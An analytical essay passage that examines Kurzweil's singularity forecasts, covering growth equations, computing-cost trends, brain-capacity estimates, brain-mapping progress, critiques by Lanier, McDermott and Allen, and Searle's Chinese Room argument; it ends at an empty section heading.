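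To get acceleration, Kurzweil added a fourth variable, *N*, for the total spending on computers, and assumed that it grows exponentially on its own. Higher spending buys more machines, which add knowledge faster, so *dW*/*dt* = *C*₂*NV*. The growth rate of knowledge is now *C*₁*C*₂*N*, which itself grows exponentially, so knowledge follows a true double exponential.

However, the solution he printed grows more slowly than a double exponential. It reads *V* = *C*ₐ(*C*_b^(*C*_c*t*))^(*C*_d*t*), which reduces to an exponential of *t*² because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. The growth rate of such a curve rises by the same amount each year, while that of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. If computing power doubled once every three years in 1930 and once a year in 2000, by 2070 it would double 1.7 times a year on the printed solution and three times a year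 on a double exponential. The slip doesn't affect his chart, because the formula he fitted to the 49 machines is a double exponential.

Two years earlier, Moravec had tried similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999), using different assumptions about how much power a given amount of knowledge yields. Some of these assumptions lead to infinite power at a definite date. The main cases compare as follows, with the constants removed.

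| Power from knowledge | Growth of knowledge | Power over time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = *W* | *dW*/*dt* = *V* | *e*ᵗ | Exponential |
| *V* = *W* | *dW*/*dt* = *e*ᵗ*V* | exp(*e*ᵗ − 1) | Double exponential |
| *V* = *W*² | *dW*/*dt* = *V* + 1 | tan² *t* | Infinite at *t* = π/2 |
| *V* = *e*^*W* | *dW*/*dt* = *V* | −1/*t* | Infinite at *t* = 0 |

The second row is Kurzweil's model with growing expenditure. In the third row, better knowledge improves each computer and increases the number of computers, so total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. In the last row, each new idea multiplies the effect of all earlier ideas.

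Moravec was surprised by how small a change turns a curve that stays finite into one that becomes infinite. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003), he considered a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to itself raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, the quantity grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. Any higher power makes it infinite in a finite time, which is one unit for a power of 2, ten for 1.1, and a hundred for 1.01.

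These cases differ in how much harder each doubling of power is than the last, which was the subject of the earlier dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. When *V* = *W*, doubling the power requires doubling the knowledge, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. When *V* = *e*^*W*, every doubling takes the same amount of new knowledge, as Yudkowsky had assumed. When *V* = *W*^2, each doubling is about 1.4 times as hard as the last, which still allows a runaway.

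Kurzweil's equations imply slower growth than his verbal description does. In the description, spending on computers grows because computers improve, but in the equations it grows regardless of whether they do. If spending instead rose in proportion to knowledge, his model would behave like the third row of the table and become infinite. He also called the proportionality of *V* and *W* conservative, since innovations usually multiply one another's effects, and he repeated this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Taken literally, the assumption that innovations multiply one another's effects gives the last row of the table. Moravec called that assumption "surely too optimistic", because much new knowledge replaces old knowledge or weakens its effect.

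Kurzweil wrote that growth rates remain finite, though extraordinarily large. His singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of the curve, which looks like a rupture only to people with today's powers of thought. But neither an exponential nor a double exponential ever turns vertical. The bend appears at different places depending on the chart's scale, and it appears decades later if the same curve is drawn to 2100 instead of 2050. To date the singularity, Kurzweil therefore also had to judge how much change people can follow.

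### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known conclusion from the law is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He derived this from an estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

The total depends on how the rate is assumed to rise within each decade. The rate doubles every decade, so by 2100 it is 1,024 times the rate in 2000. If each whole decade is counted at its final rate, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate. But this overcounts, because the rate reaches those values only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years.

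Kurzweil seems to have used each decade's closing rate throughout. He said that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, which matches the closing rates (20 + 40 + 5 × 8 = 100), while continuous growth gives nearly 30. For the whole twentieth century, closing rates give 20 years of progress and continuous growth gives about 14. Kurzweil put this figure at 25 in the 2001 essay and at 20 in another version of the same passage, reprinted in *celebrating*. These differences are small compared with the claim itself, since even 14,800 years of progress would be astonishing.

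The historian Michael Bess drew a more extreme conclusion in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He started from the claim that the twentieth century amounts to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, supposed that the process doubles in 14 years, again in seven, "and so on", and called the result absurd. If the intervals halved each time, infinitely many steps would fit into 28 years. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress at the 2000 rate take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of these intervals grows without limit, so there is no final date.

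The more serious problem is that a year of progress has no definition. Kurzweil measured the rate of progress by how long paradigm shifts take, but he gave no rule for deciding what counts as one, or whether the World Wide Web is as large a shift as the printing press. His 2001 essay gives different rates for different technologies: the power of wireless communication doubles every 10 to 11 months, computing per dollar doubles every year, and component width shrinks by a factor of 5.6 in a decade. None of these is his overall rate, which doubles every ten years, and nobody can check that rate without first choosing what to measure.

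### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, supplied much of Kurzweil's historical material. He had collected thirteen lists of the major events in the history of life and technology, and Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists, including these, to show that the gaps between events shrink towards the present. Modis did not welcome this use of his work. In 2005 he and four other editors of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* were assigned to review *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis recalled that ten years earlier he had thought he was the first to discover the subject, but then found a growing "cult" around it and kept his distance.

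His review, *The Singularity Myth* (Modis 2005), called the book one of the most serious on its subject but said it lacked scientific rigour. He complained that Kurzweil and his allies did not define terms precisely, verify data carefully or estimate uncertainties.

Milestones are especially open to this complaint because somebody has to choose them. Modis himself used dates that average clusters of events. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that the whole pattern arises because people choose events by their distance from the present. If a historian picks one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from ten years ago, the gaps are 900 and 90 years, so history appears to have sped up tenfold. A historian who did the same in 1700 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1700.

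Using many lists guards against one compiler's preferences but not against a habit that all compilers share. There was still an acceleration, since billions of years passed between the first cells and the first tools, but the objection makes the recent end of the chart unreliable, and Kurzweil needed that end for his forecast. The 49 machines are better evidence because their speed and price are measurable.

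Modis forecast that the rate of change would soon begin to fall, because he thought it had been following an S-curve and was near its steepest point. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2013), he calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. With twenty more years of data, he wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend implied great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had occurred. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

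This is weaker evidence against extending the milestone chart than it appears. Whether a milestone occurred in 2015 depends on selection as much as the earlier entries did, and advocates of a singularity could nominate some advance in neural networks. The gaps between the predicted dates also shrink from seven years to three, and at that ratio infinitely many milestones would have to occur by about 2021. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* accordingly treats the series as a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil denied that growth becomes infinite, so the milestone chart is poor support for his equations.

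The disagreement about S-curves is harder to settle from data. Early on, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so someone who sees only the early part can't tell which curve it belongs to. A quantity that has reached a hundredth of its ceiling is only 1 per cent below the exponential it began on, and at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 per cent below. At half the ceiling it is 50 per cent below, but by then the slowdown is obvious.

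Kurzweil answered this kind of objection by arguing that a new S-curve takes over from the old one. Modis knew the argument and had studied such chains himself. In *there will be no singularity extended* (Modis 2011), he replied that slow periods separate the successive curves, so a chain of them will not produce runaway growth by the middle of the century. The transistor shows that a successor can be ready in time. But Kurzweil's law doesn't guarantee one, and in his charts of memory and communications, growth visibly levels off before it speeds up again. A lull of a few years matters much more to a forecast for a particular decade than to a century-long trend.

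### Whether the trend is a law

Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers plan their factories around the expected schedule, and their customers and suppliers plan around it too, which helps make the forecast come true. Kurzweil saw the trend as one example of technological evolution. The earlier paradigms are good evidence for his view, because the makers of census machines and vacuum-tube computers had no Moore's law to follow, yet speed per dollar improved.

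The record shows that the cause was broader than a chip industry target, but not that it will continue. One can say what observation would refute a law of physics, but Kurzweil did not say how long a pause between paradigms would refute his law. He also applied it to all of technology while testing it mainly on information technology, where he found "remarkable precision". The online *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* objects that he seems to pick the technologies that fit. Airliners, for instance, do not fit, since they fly no faster now than in the 1960s.

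Kurzweil nevertheless treated the outcome as practically certain. He compared ethical controversies to stones in a stream, which the water flows around (*celebrating*). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, describes him as offering an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. His feedback argument goes beyond the trend by giving a reason why tools should improve the making of tools. But it is compatible with any of the growth curves in the table above, and with growth that slows because each improvement is harder than the last. Hal Finney raised that possibility against Moravec's equations in the 1999 mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec*, adding that large numbers of computers and people would lose effort coordinating their work.

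### Nordhaus's economic tests

Another participant in that exchange complained more sharply that such equations reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in 2018, later applied that research to the singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defined an economic singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year and asked what would have to happen first.

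He began by observing that faster computers don't necessarily make the economy grow faster. People can't eat electronic output, and production also uses labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily producers can replace these other inputs with information, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing halves and firms more than double the computing they use per worker, the elasticity is above 1 and computing takes a growing share of spending. If they less than double it, computing's share shrinks and the economy eventually grows only as fast as its slowest-growing essential input.

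With an elasticity above 1, the economy gradually comes to consist of information capital producing more information capital. Its growth rate then rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's. In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of 1.25 and let the productivity of capital improve by 10 per cent a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades but became extremely fast after about 70 years. He then looked for signs of this process in American data.

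| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
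| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, over a century away |
| Hidden gains appear in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. The productivity result is the most damaging to Kurzweil. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, it would have been about 32 times as high in the 2000s as in the 1950s, yet productivity grew more slowly in the 2000s. Defenders can answer that official statistics miss the value of new devices, as Google's chief economist Hal Varian has argued. Nordhaus accepted that the statistics miss some of this value, but if computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, the industries that use them should have shown unexplained gains, and they did not.

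The estimates of a century or more are weaker. Nordhaus got them by extending slow trends in a straight line, a method Kurzweil criticised as the "intuitive linear" view. Nordhaus's own simulation shows a long quiet period before the acceleration, so these tests can show that a singularity was not under way by 2014 but can't rule out a sudden start later.

Kurzweil expected knowledge to make up practically the whole value of products by 2030, with nanotechnology and AI able to turn software into almost any physical object (*celebrating*). In effect he was predicting an elasticity of substitution well above 1, though he did not put it in those terms. But a high share of knowledge in a product's price isn't enough to show a high elasticity, because a telephone whose materials cost a few pennies still can't be made without them.

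### Computing power per dollar since 2001

Nordhaus also updated his measurements of the cost of computing and gave an average decline of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. A decline that steep would have made computing 10²⁴ times cheaper over the period, but the vertical scale of his chart covers a factor of only 10¹⁶. He probably meant that computing power per dollar grew by 53 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 20 months.

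Kurzweil's formula gives an average of 57 per cent a year for the same period, so it matches the long-run total well. But steady growth of 53 per cent a year, with no acceleration, gives a similar long-run average, so the two differ clearly only in the recent rate. By 2014 the formula required computing power per dollar to grow by 98 per cent a year.

Kurzweil explained the yearly doubling of computing power by noting that every two years the number of transistors on a chip doubled and the smaller circuits ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled. Around 2005 the clock speeds of ordinary processors stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster switching made the chips too hot, and speeds have risen only modestly since. Without the gain in speed, doubling the number of transistors every two years only doubles computing power in that time, instead of quadrupling it.

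Manufacturers began using many processors at once. Nordhaus judged that parallel computing, cloud services and better software appeared to have made up for slower progress in chips in many applications. But parallel computing helps only when a task can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. The computation in neural networks divides very well, so the stall affected AI less than most software.

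The fastest supercomputers kept up their pace for another decade, with speeds growing by 82 per cent a year from 2007 to 2016, according to Nordhaus. The record in 2016 was 93 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in late 2024, a slower growth rate of about 42 per cent a year since 2016. Governments can raise these speeds by buying larger machines, so the speeds are an imperfect guide to the price of computing.

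Graphics cards, the parallel processors that many AI researchers use, give a more direct comparison. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, launched in 2017 at 699 dollars, performed about 11 trillion standard operations per second. The RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at 1,999 dollars, performed about 105 trillion. Computing power per dollar therefore roughly tripled in eight years, or quadrupled after inflation, while under Kurzweil's formula it would have grown more than three hundredfold. Newer cards have gained more on the less precise arithmetic that is sufficient for neural networks, so the comparison understates progress in AI hardware. Even so, it shows no clear accelerating trend.

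Moore's law did not end in 2019 as Kurzweil had expected. Manufacturers were still fitting more transistors on a chip after that year, though chips have improved less per year than he predicted. Some manufacturers now stack memory circuits in many layers, but no nanotube processor has replaced silicon.

A slower rate also makes the forecasts more sensitive to error. Kurzweil wrote that his dates would move by relatively few years even if his estimate of the brain's capacity was wrong by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold error moves a date by ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, but by forty years if it doubles every four.

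## Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called hardware as powerful as a brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He said a machine also needs the software of intelligence, meaning how its resources are organised and what they contain. He planned to get that software mainly by reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning and modelling it to work out its methods, then reproducing them in machines. His forecast therefore depended on estimates of how much computing a brain does and how soon neuroscientists would understand its methods.

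### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil counted connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and supposed that every connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He considered this figure conservatively high. Together with his formula for the growth of computing, it implied that 1,000 dollars would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. For the years from 2000 onward, he assumed that computers would mostly do the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which he thought was at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculation. That assumption alone moved his dates about six years earlier.

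Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started instead from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
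3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The result is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. Step 4 is the weakest because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina. The estimate could also be scaled by number of neurons instead of size. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so this would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, an account of his own forecasts, he recalled an earlier estimate of 10¹³, also based on neuron count.

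Much of the gap between the two men's estimates exists because they measured different things. Moravec's total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together without modelling any one of them. Kurzweil counted every operation at every connection, whether or not a program would need it. But he also accepted Moravec and others' suggestion that efficient simulations need about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons could in theory perform. Dividing Kurzweil's total by 1,000 gives 2 × 10¹³, which lies between Moravec's earlier and later figures.

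Each factor of ten between the estimates takes about 3.3 doublings of computing power (log₂ 10), so the dates shift as follows.

| Time for computing per dollar to double | Shift for each factor of ten | Shift from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | Shift from 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 7.6 years | 11 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| 4 years | 13 years | 31 years | 44 years |

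Kurzweil expected at least the speed in the first row, but at the four-year doubling time of recent graphics cards, the two men's estimates give dates a generation apart. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

The largest machines were the first to reach Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed. The record supercomputer of 2016 was already more than four times as fast as that estimate, and El Capitan is about 85 times as fast. Nobody has run a working copy of a human mind on either machine. Moravec had argued that a delay was likely because nobody would use a 20-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of real people are available. Nobody had the necessary software either.

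### From scans to working models

Kurzweil thought engineers could copy the brain's design because the brain is available to inspect. The most direct method was to freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. A condemned murderer had already allowed scientists to scan his whole body after death, and the resulting 10 billion bytes of data were on the internet, but the scan was far too coarse for copying a brain. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, which Kurzweil thought was close to what reverse engineering would need. For scanning living people, he expected nanobots to be available by about 2030. Billions of these robots, each the size of a blood cell or smaller, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every important feature from close by.

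In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted complete maps of the human brain's neurons, connections and synapses by the third decade of the century. In 2002 he forecast detailed models and complete maps within thirty years, or by 2032.

Kurzweil saw two uses for a brain scan. One was to download a particular person by reproducing every detail of that person's brain in a computer. He thought this required understanding how neurons work locally, but not all the higher processes of thought. The other use, which was his main route to intelligent machines, was to work out the method that a brain region uses and write a program that does the same job. Engineers could then leave out most of the biological detail, improve the method and run it on circuits that he estimated were over ten million times as fast as neurons.

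Kurzweil's best example was Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, built from studies of particular types of neuron and data on how they connect. The model has five parallel pathways. In the brain, one kind of cell measures the energy in a sound, another sharpens its timing, and another detects sudden onsets, while separate regions compare its arrival time and loudness at the two ears. Watts's program reproduced the intermediate results at each stage and could locate and identify sounds in real time, with many of the properties of human hearing.

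The model shows that the plan can work, but hearing was a favourable case. Scientists know what the early stages of hearing are for, and they can test a model by playing it a sound and checking where it places the source. Moravec chose the retina for the same reason, remarking that its function is straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries. Nobody can yet specify as clearly what the regions that people use to plan a career or follow an argument do, so success with the senses is weak evidence about how long it will take to copy those regions.

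Kurzweil also argued that engineers could already make artificial neurons that were "functionally equivalent" to real ones, meaning that they did the same things in a different material. Researchers in San Diego had connected electronic neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an all-biological one. This is good evidence that the researchers had modelled those neurons accurately. It is weaker evidence that engineers could copy a large brain, because the main difficulty there is finding out what billions of cells do together.

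Kurzweil also expected the task to be manageable because the brain develops from a much smaller initial design. A full description of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome contains only about a billion. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he put the information needed for the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. He attributed the rest of the adult brain's information to experience. He argued that an engineer who understood the repeating patterns in each region would not have to copy every connection.

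This argument limits how much the brain's starting design can contain, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to discover. A short recipe can be very hard to work out from its results, and a genome produces a brain only with the help of a living cell and a developing body. The argument also suggests that if most of what an adult brain contains comes from experience, engineers might do better to build a simple learning system instead and give it a great deal to learn from.

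### Why faster computers might not bring better software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the assumption that software improves along with hardware. He described programmers' failure to write much better software as computers got much faster as the "Great Shame" of his field. Ten years earlier, his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching. He had to leave the same job running overnight on his new laptop, even though it was far faster and had far more storage.

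Lanier gave several causes. One is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger in the same time. If each added item doubles the work, the same computer can handle only about twenty more items. Another is that parts of a machine improve at different rates. The disks in Lanier's laptops had grown faster than the connections to them, so the connections became a bottleneck.

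Lanier stressed brittleness more than any other cause. He wrote that software "breaks before it bends", so one small incompatibility can stop a whole program. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to replace, and programmers under pressure to release new versions leave problems for their successors. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was fast enough to overcome these problems without new ideas. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks" in which almost everyone worked on maintaining computers.

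Lanier also considered whether a neural network might grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. He doubted it, because in every case he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that people remember old software too fondly. In 1985 a speech recognition program cost 5,000 dollars, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By the time of his reply, a far better one cost 50 dollars. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition was an exception. It was one because Kurzweil's colleagues had played a computer thousands of hours of recorded speech and corrected its mistakes, rather than writing rules for every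 sound, so faster machines and more recordings improved the result directly. Lanier was largely right about programs that people write line by line, but his argument was much weaker against programs that learn from examples.

### McDermott on the missing argument

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a different objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006), his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He complained that the book lacks the argument its conclusion needs. Charts can show that computers are getting faster and scanners sharper, but neither trend shows that anyone will turn the scans into a theory of how people think, or that AI will succeed by some other means.

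Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, answered McDermott the following year in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He rejected McDermott's arguments against machines that repeatedly improve themselves, and praised Kurzweil for working out one plausible scenario in detail. But Goertzel did not think that human-level AI had to come first from emulating a brain. He described an alternative in which it came from programs that act in virtual worlds and are unlike human minds. In defending Kurzweil this way, Goertzel conceded much of McDermott's point, because a scenario can be plausible without giving us reason to expect success by a given date.

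Kurzweil liked to compare brain scanning to the human genome project. Critics had said the project would take thousands of years at the speed of the early equipment, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who judges future scanners by present ones, but not to McDermott, because biologists read the genome without learning what most of it does.

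### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had paid for a large institute for brain research. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review, with a title that turned Kurzweil's own against him. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument step by step. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

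- reach a detailed scientific understanding of the brain;
- duplicate a brain;
- create something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Understanding the brain by then would require science to accelerate massively, but they expected it to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that the more closely scientists study the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, and the harder its structure becomes to understand.

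Hanson had similarly claimed that better chip-design tools had only kept pace with harder problems. If neuroscientists' instruments became twice as good every two years, but each step in understanding took twice as much work as the last, progress would be steady rather than exponential. Allen and Greaves did not measure either rate, so their argument gives a reason to doubt Kurzweil's schedule but does not disprove it.

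Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. He repeated that the brain's design has to fit into the genome and that its regions reuse the same patterns, so there are far fewer designs to learn than structures to map. To defend his case on software, he cited a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 of the speedup and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

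The planning example is strong evidence against the claim that software never improves, but it concerns a precisely stated mathematical problem, where everybody agrees on what counts as a solution. The point about repetition addresses the complexity brake more directly. It would answer that argument if the variation that neuroscientists keep finding turned out not to matter to how the brain works, which is what Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about.

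### How far brain mapping has come

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2025 no simulation reproduced the worm's whole range of behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much about how strongly they affect one another, how the connections change, and what chemical signals pass between cells outside those connections. The gap McDermott described between a map and a theory therefore exists even for an animal with a few hundred neurons.

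Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and in 2025 another team mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's map into a simulation with very simple model neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. This supports Kurzweil's claim that modellers can leave out most of the biological detail, although predicting one response falls far short of reproducing everything a fly does.

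Scientists have mapped the complete wiring of only small pieces of mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger. Later that year the institute Paul Allen founded and its Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer. They built the simulation from data on cell types and connections between regions, because nobody had a complete scan of one animal's cortex to copy.

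Scientists have also mapped only a fragment of the human brain. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google described about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient. The images took up 1.4 million billion bytes, about as much as Kurzweil had expected for the finished description of a whole brain, though raw images take up more space than the information scientists extract from them. The brain contains 1.5 million pieces of that size, by Moravec's figure for its volume. To map them all by 2032, scientists would have to double the volume they can map about every five months from 2024. That deadline has not passed, but Kurzweil's nanobots do not exist and no current method comes close to that pace.

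### The systems that took the lead

The most capable AI systems of 2026 descend from a crude early model of the neuron rather than from brain scans. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logical switch that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such switches can carry out simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces many of today's most powerful neural networks back to their work. Engineers have since replaced the switches with units that take graded values and added learning procedures, which they found without mapping a brain.

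In Kurzweil's defence, some of the borrowing was more specific. For example, the layered arrangement of networks that recognise images comes partly from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. But those experiments date from around 1960, and engineers used them as a loose inspiration, whereas Kurzweil had expected progress to come from closer imitation. In 2001 he presented newer, highly detailed models of neurons as more promising than the "mathematically simplified" ones in many existing networks, but the simplified ones proved more successful.

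In the same essay, Kurzweil also described a second route, which came much closer to what happened. Engineers would train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and model the knowledge in written documents. He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the second decade of the 21st century, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. He added that one machine could learn a skill slowly and pass it on to others in seconds. Moravec similarly predicted in 1998 that large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the machines they served, would process big sets of training examples and distil the results into programs for millions of robots. Developers of modern language models follow this pattern when they train a model on enormous amounts of text in data centres and then run many copies.

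The route Kurzweil called the most compelling did not become the leading one, but his claim that machines would acquire abilities by learning patterns held up. Good had made the same claim in 1965, but it was far from common when Lanier and Allen were writing, and its success counts against part of their case. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about the brain, but their argument depended on all three ways of producing the software failing, and engineers building it from scratch made much faster progress than the two men expected.

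The outcome weakens the link between Kurzweil's reasoning and his dates. He dated human-level machines by estimating when computers would match the brain and when scanners would reveal its methods. But a machine that does not copy the brain might need far more than the brain's estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second if its design is less efficient, or fewer if it is more efficient. The estimate also leaves out training, which takes a great deal of computing over weeks or months before anyone can use a network. If human-level AI arrives near one of Kurzweil's dates, that will support his general confidence in cheap computing more than his account of how the software would be found.

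Kurzweil's plan still has some value as a fallback. If learning systems stopped improving well short of human ability, engineers could in principle go back to copying the human brain, the one example of general intelligence they know works. The fly simulation makes this more credible than it was in 2001, but on present evidence a copied human brain is much further away than he thought.

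## Searle's dispute with Kurzweil over computation and mind

Allen, Lanier and McDermott doubted that engineers would find the software Kurzweil needed. Searle's objection didn't depend on that. In "I Married a Computer", his review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (The New York Review of Books, 8 April 1999), he assumed for the sake of argument that Kurzweil was right about how much computing power would grow and what computers would be able to do. He argued that even then, nobody would have a reason to think that a computer understands anything or is conscious.

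The dispute mattered in practice to Kurzweil's readers because he expected people to download themselves into better hardware within a few decades. "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote. A person who did this might live longer if the new hardware were conscious, but if it only behaved as though it were, the person would be dead and a machine would have taken their place.

### The Chinese Room in three premises

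The review relied on a thought experiment Searle had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back correct answers, so the people conclude that somebody in the room speaks Chinese, although he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either. His original target was Roger Schank's group at Yale, which claimed that its programs understood the short stories they answered questions about.

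Searle later put the argument in more general terms, as three premises and a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes this version.

1. Programs are syntax. Their rules deal with the form of symbols, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have meaning. A thought about Manhattan is about a real place.
3. Syntax is not enough for meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

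Searle's conclusion contradicts strong AI in his sense, but it doesn't rule out thinking machines, because he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks. According to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument concerns understanding and does not directly support the conclusions about consciousness that Searle drew later. Someone could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is conscious in the way a dog is but has no language. Searle linked understanding to consciousness because he thought meaning depends on consciousness.

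Premises 1 and 2 look harmless, and the room is supposed to establish premise 3. Most of the standard replies therefore attack that premise.

| Reply | Claim | Where it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and notes does | Premise 3 |
| Virtual mind | Running the program creates a new agent that understands, distinct from the man and the room | Premise 3 |
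| Brain simulator | A program that imitates every neuron of a Chinese speaker would understand | Premise 3 |
| Other minds | People judge one another's understanding by behaviour, so the same behaviour should count in a machine | Premise 3, or else the evidence for premise 2 in other people |
| Robot | Cameras and limbs connect the symbols to the world and give them meaning | None of the premises; it denies that the conclusion covers a robot |
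| Causal structure | A running program is a physical process with its own causes and effects | Premise 1 |

### Deep Blue and the Chess Room

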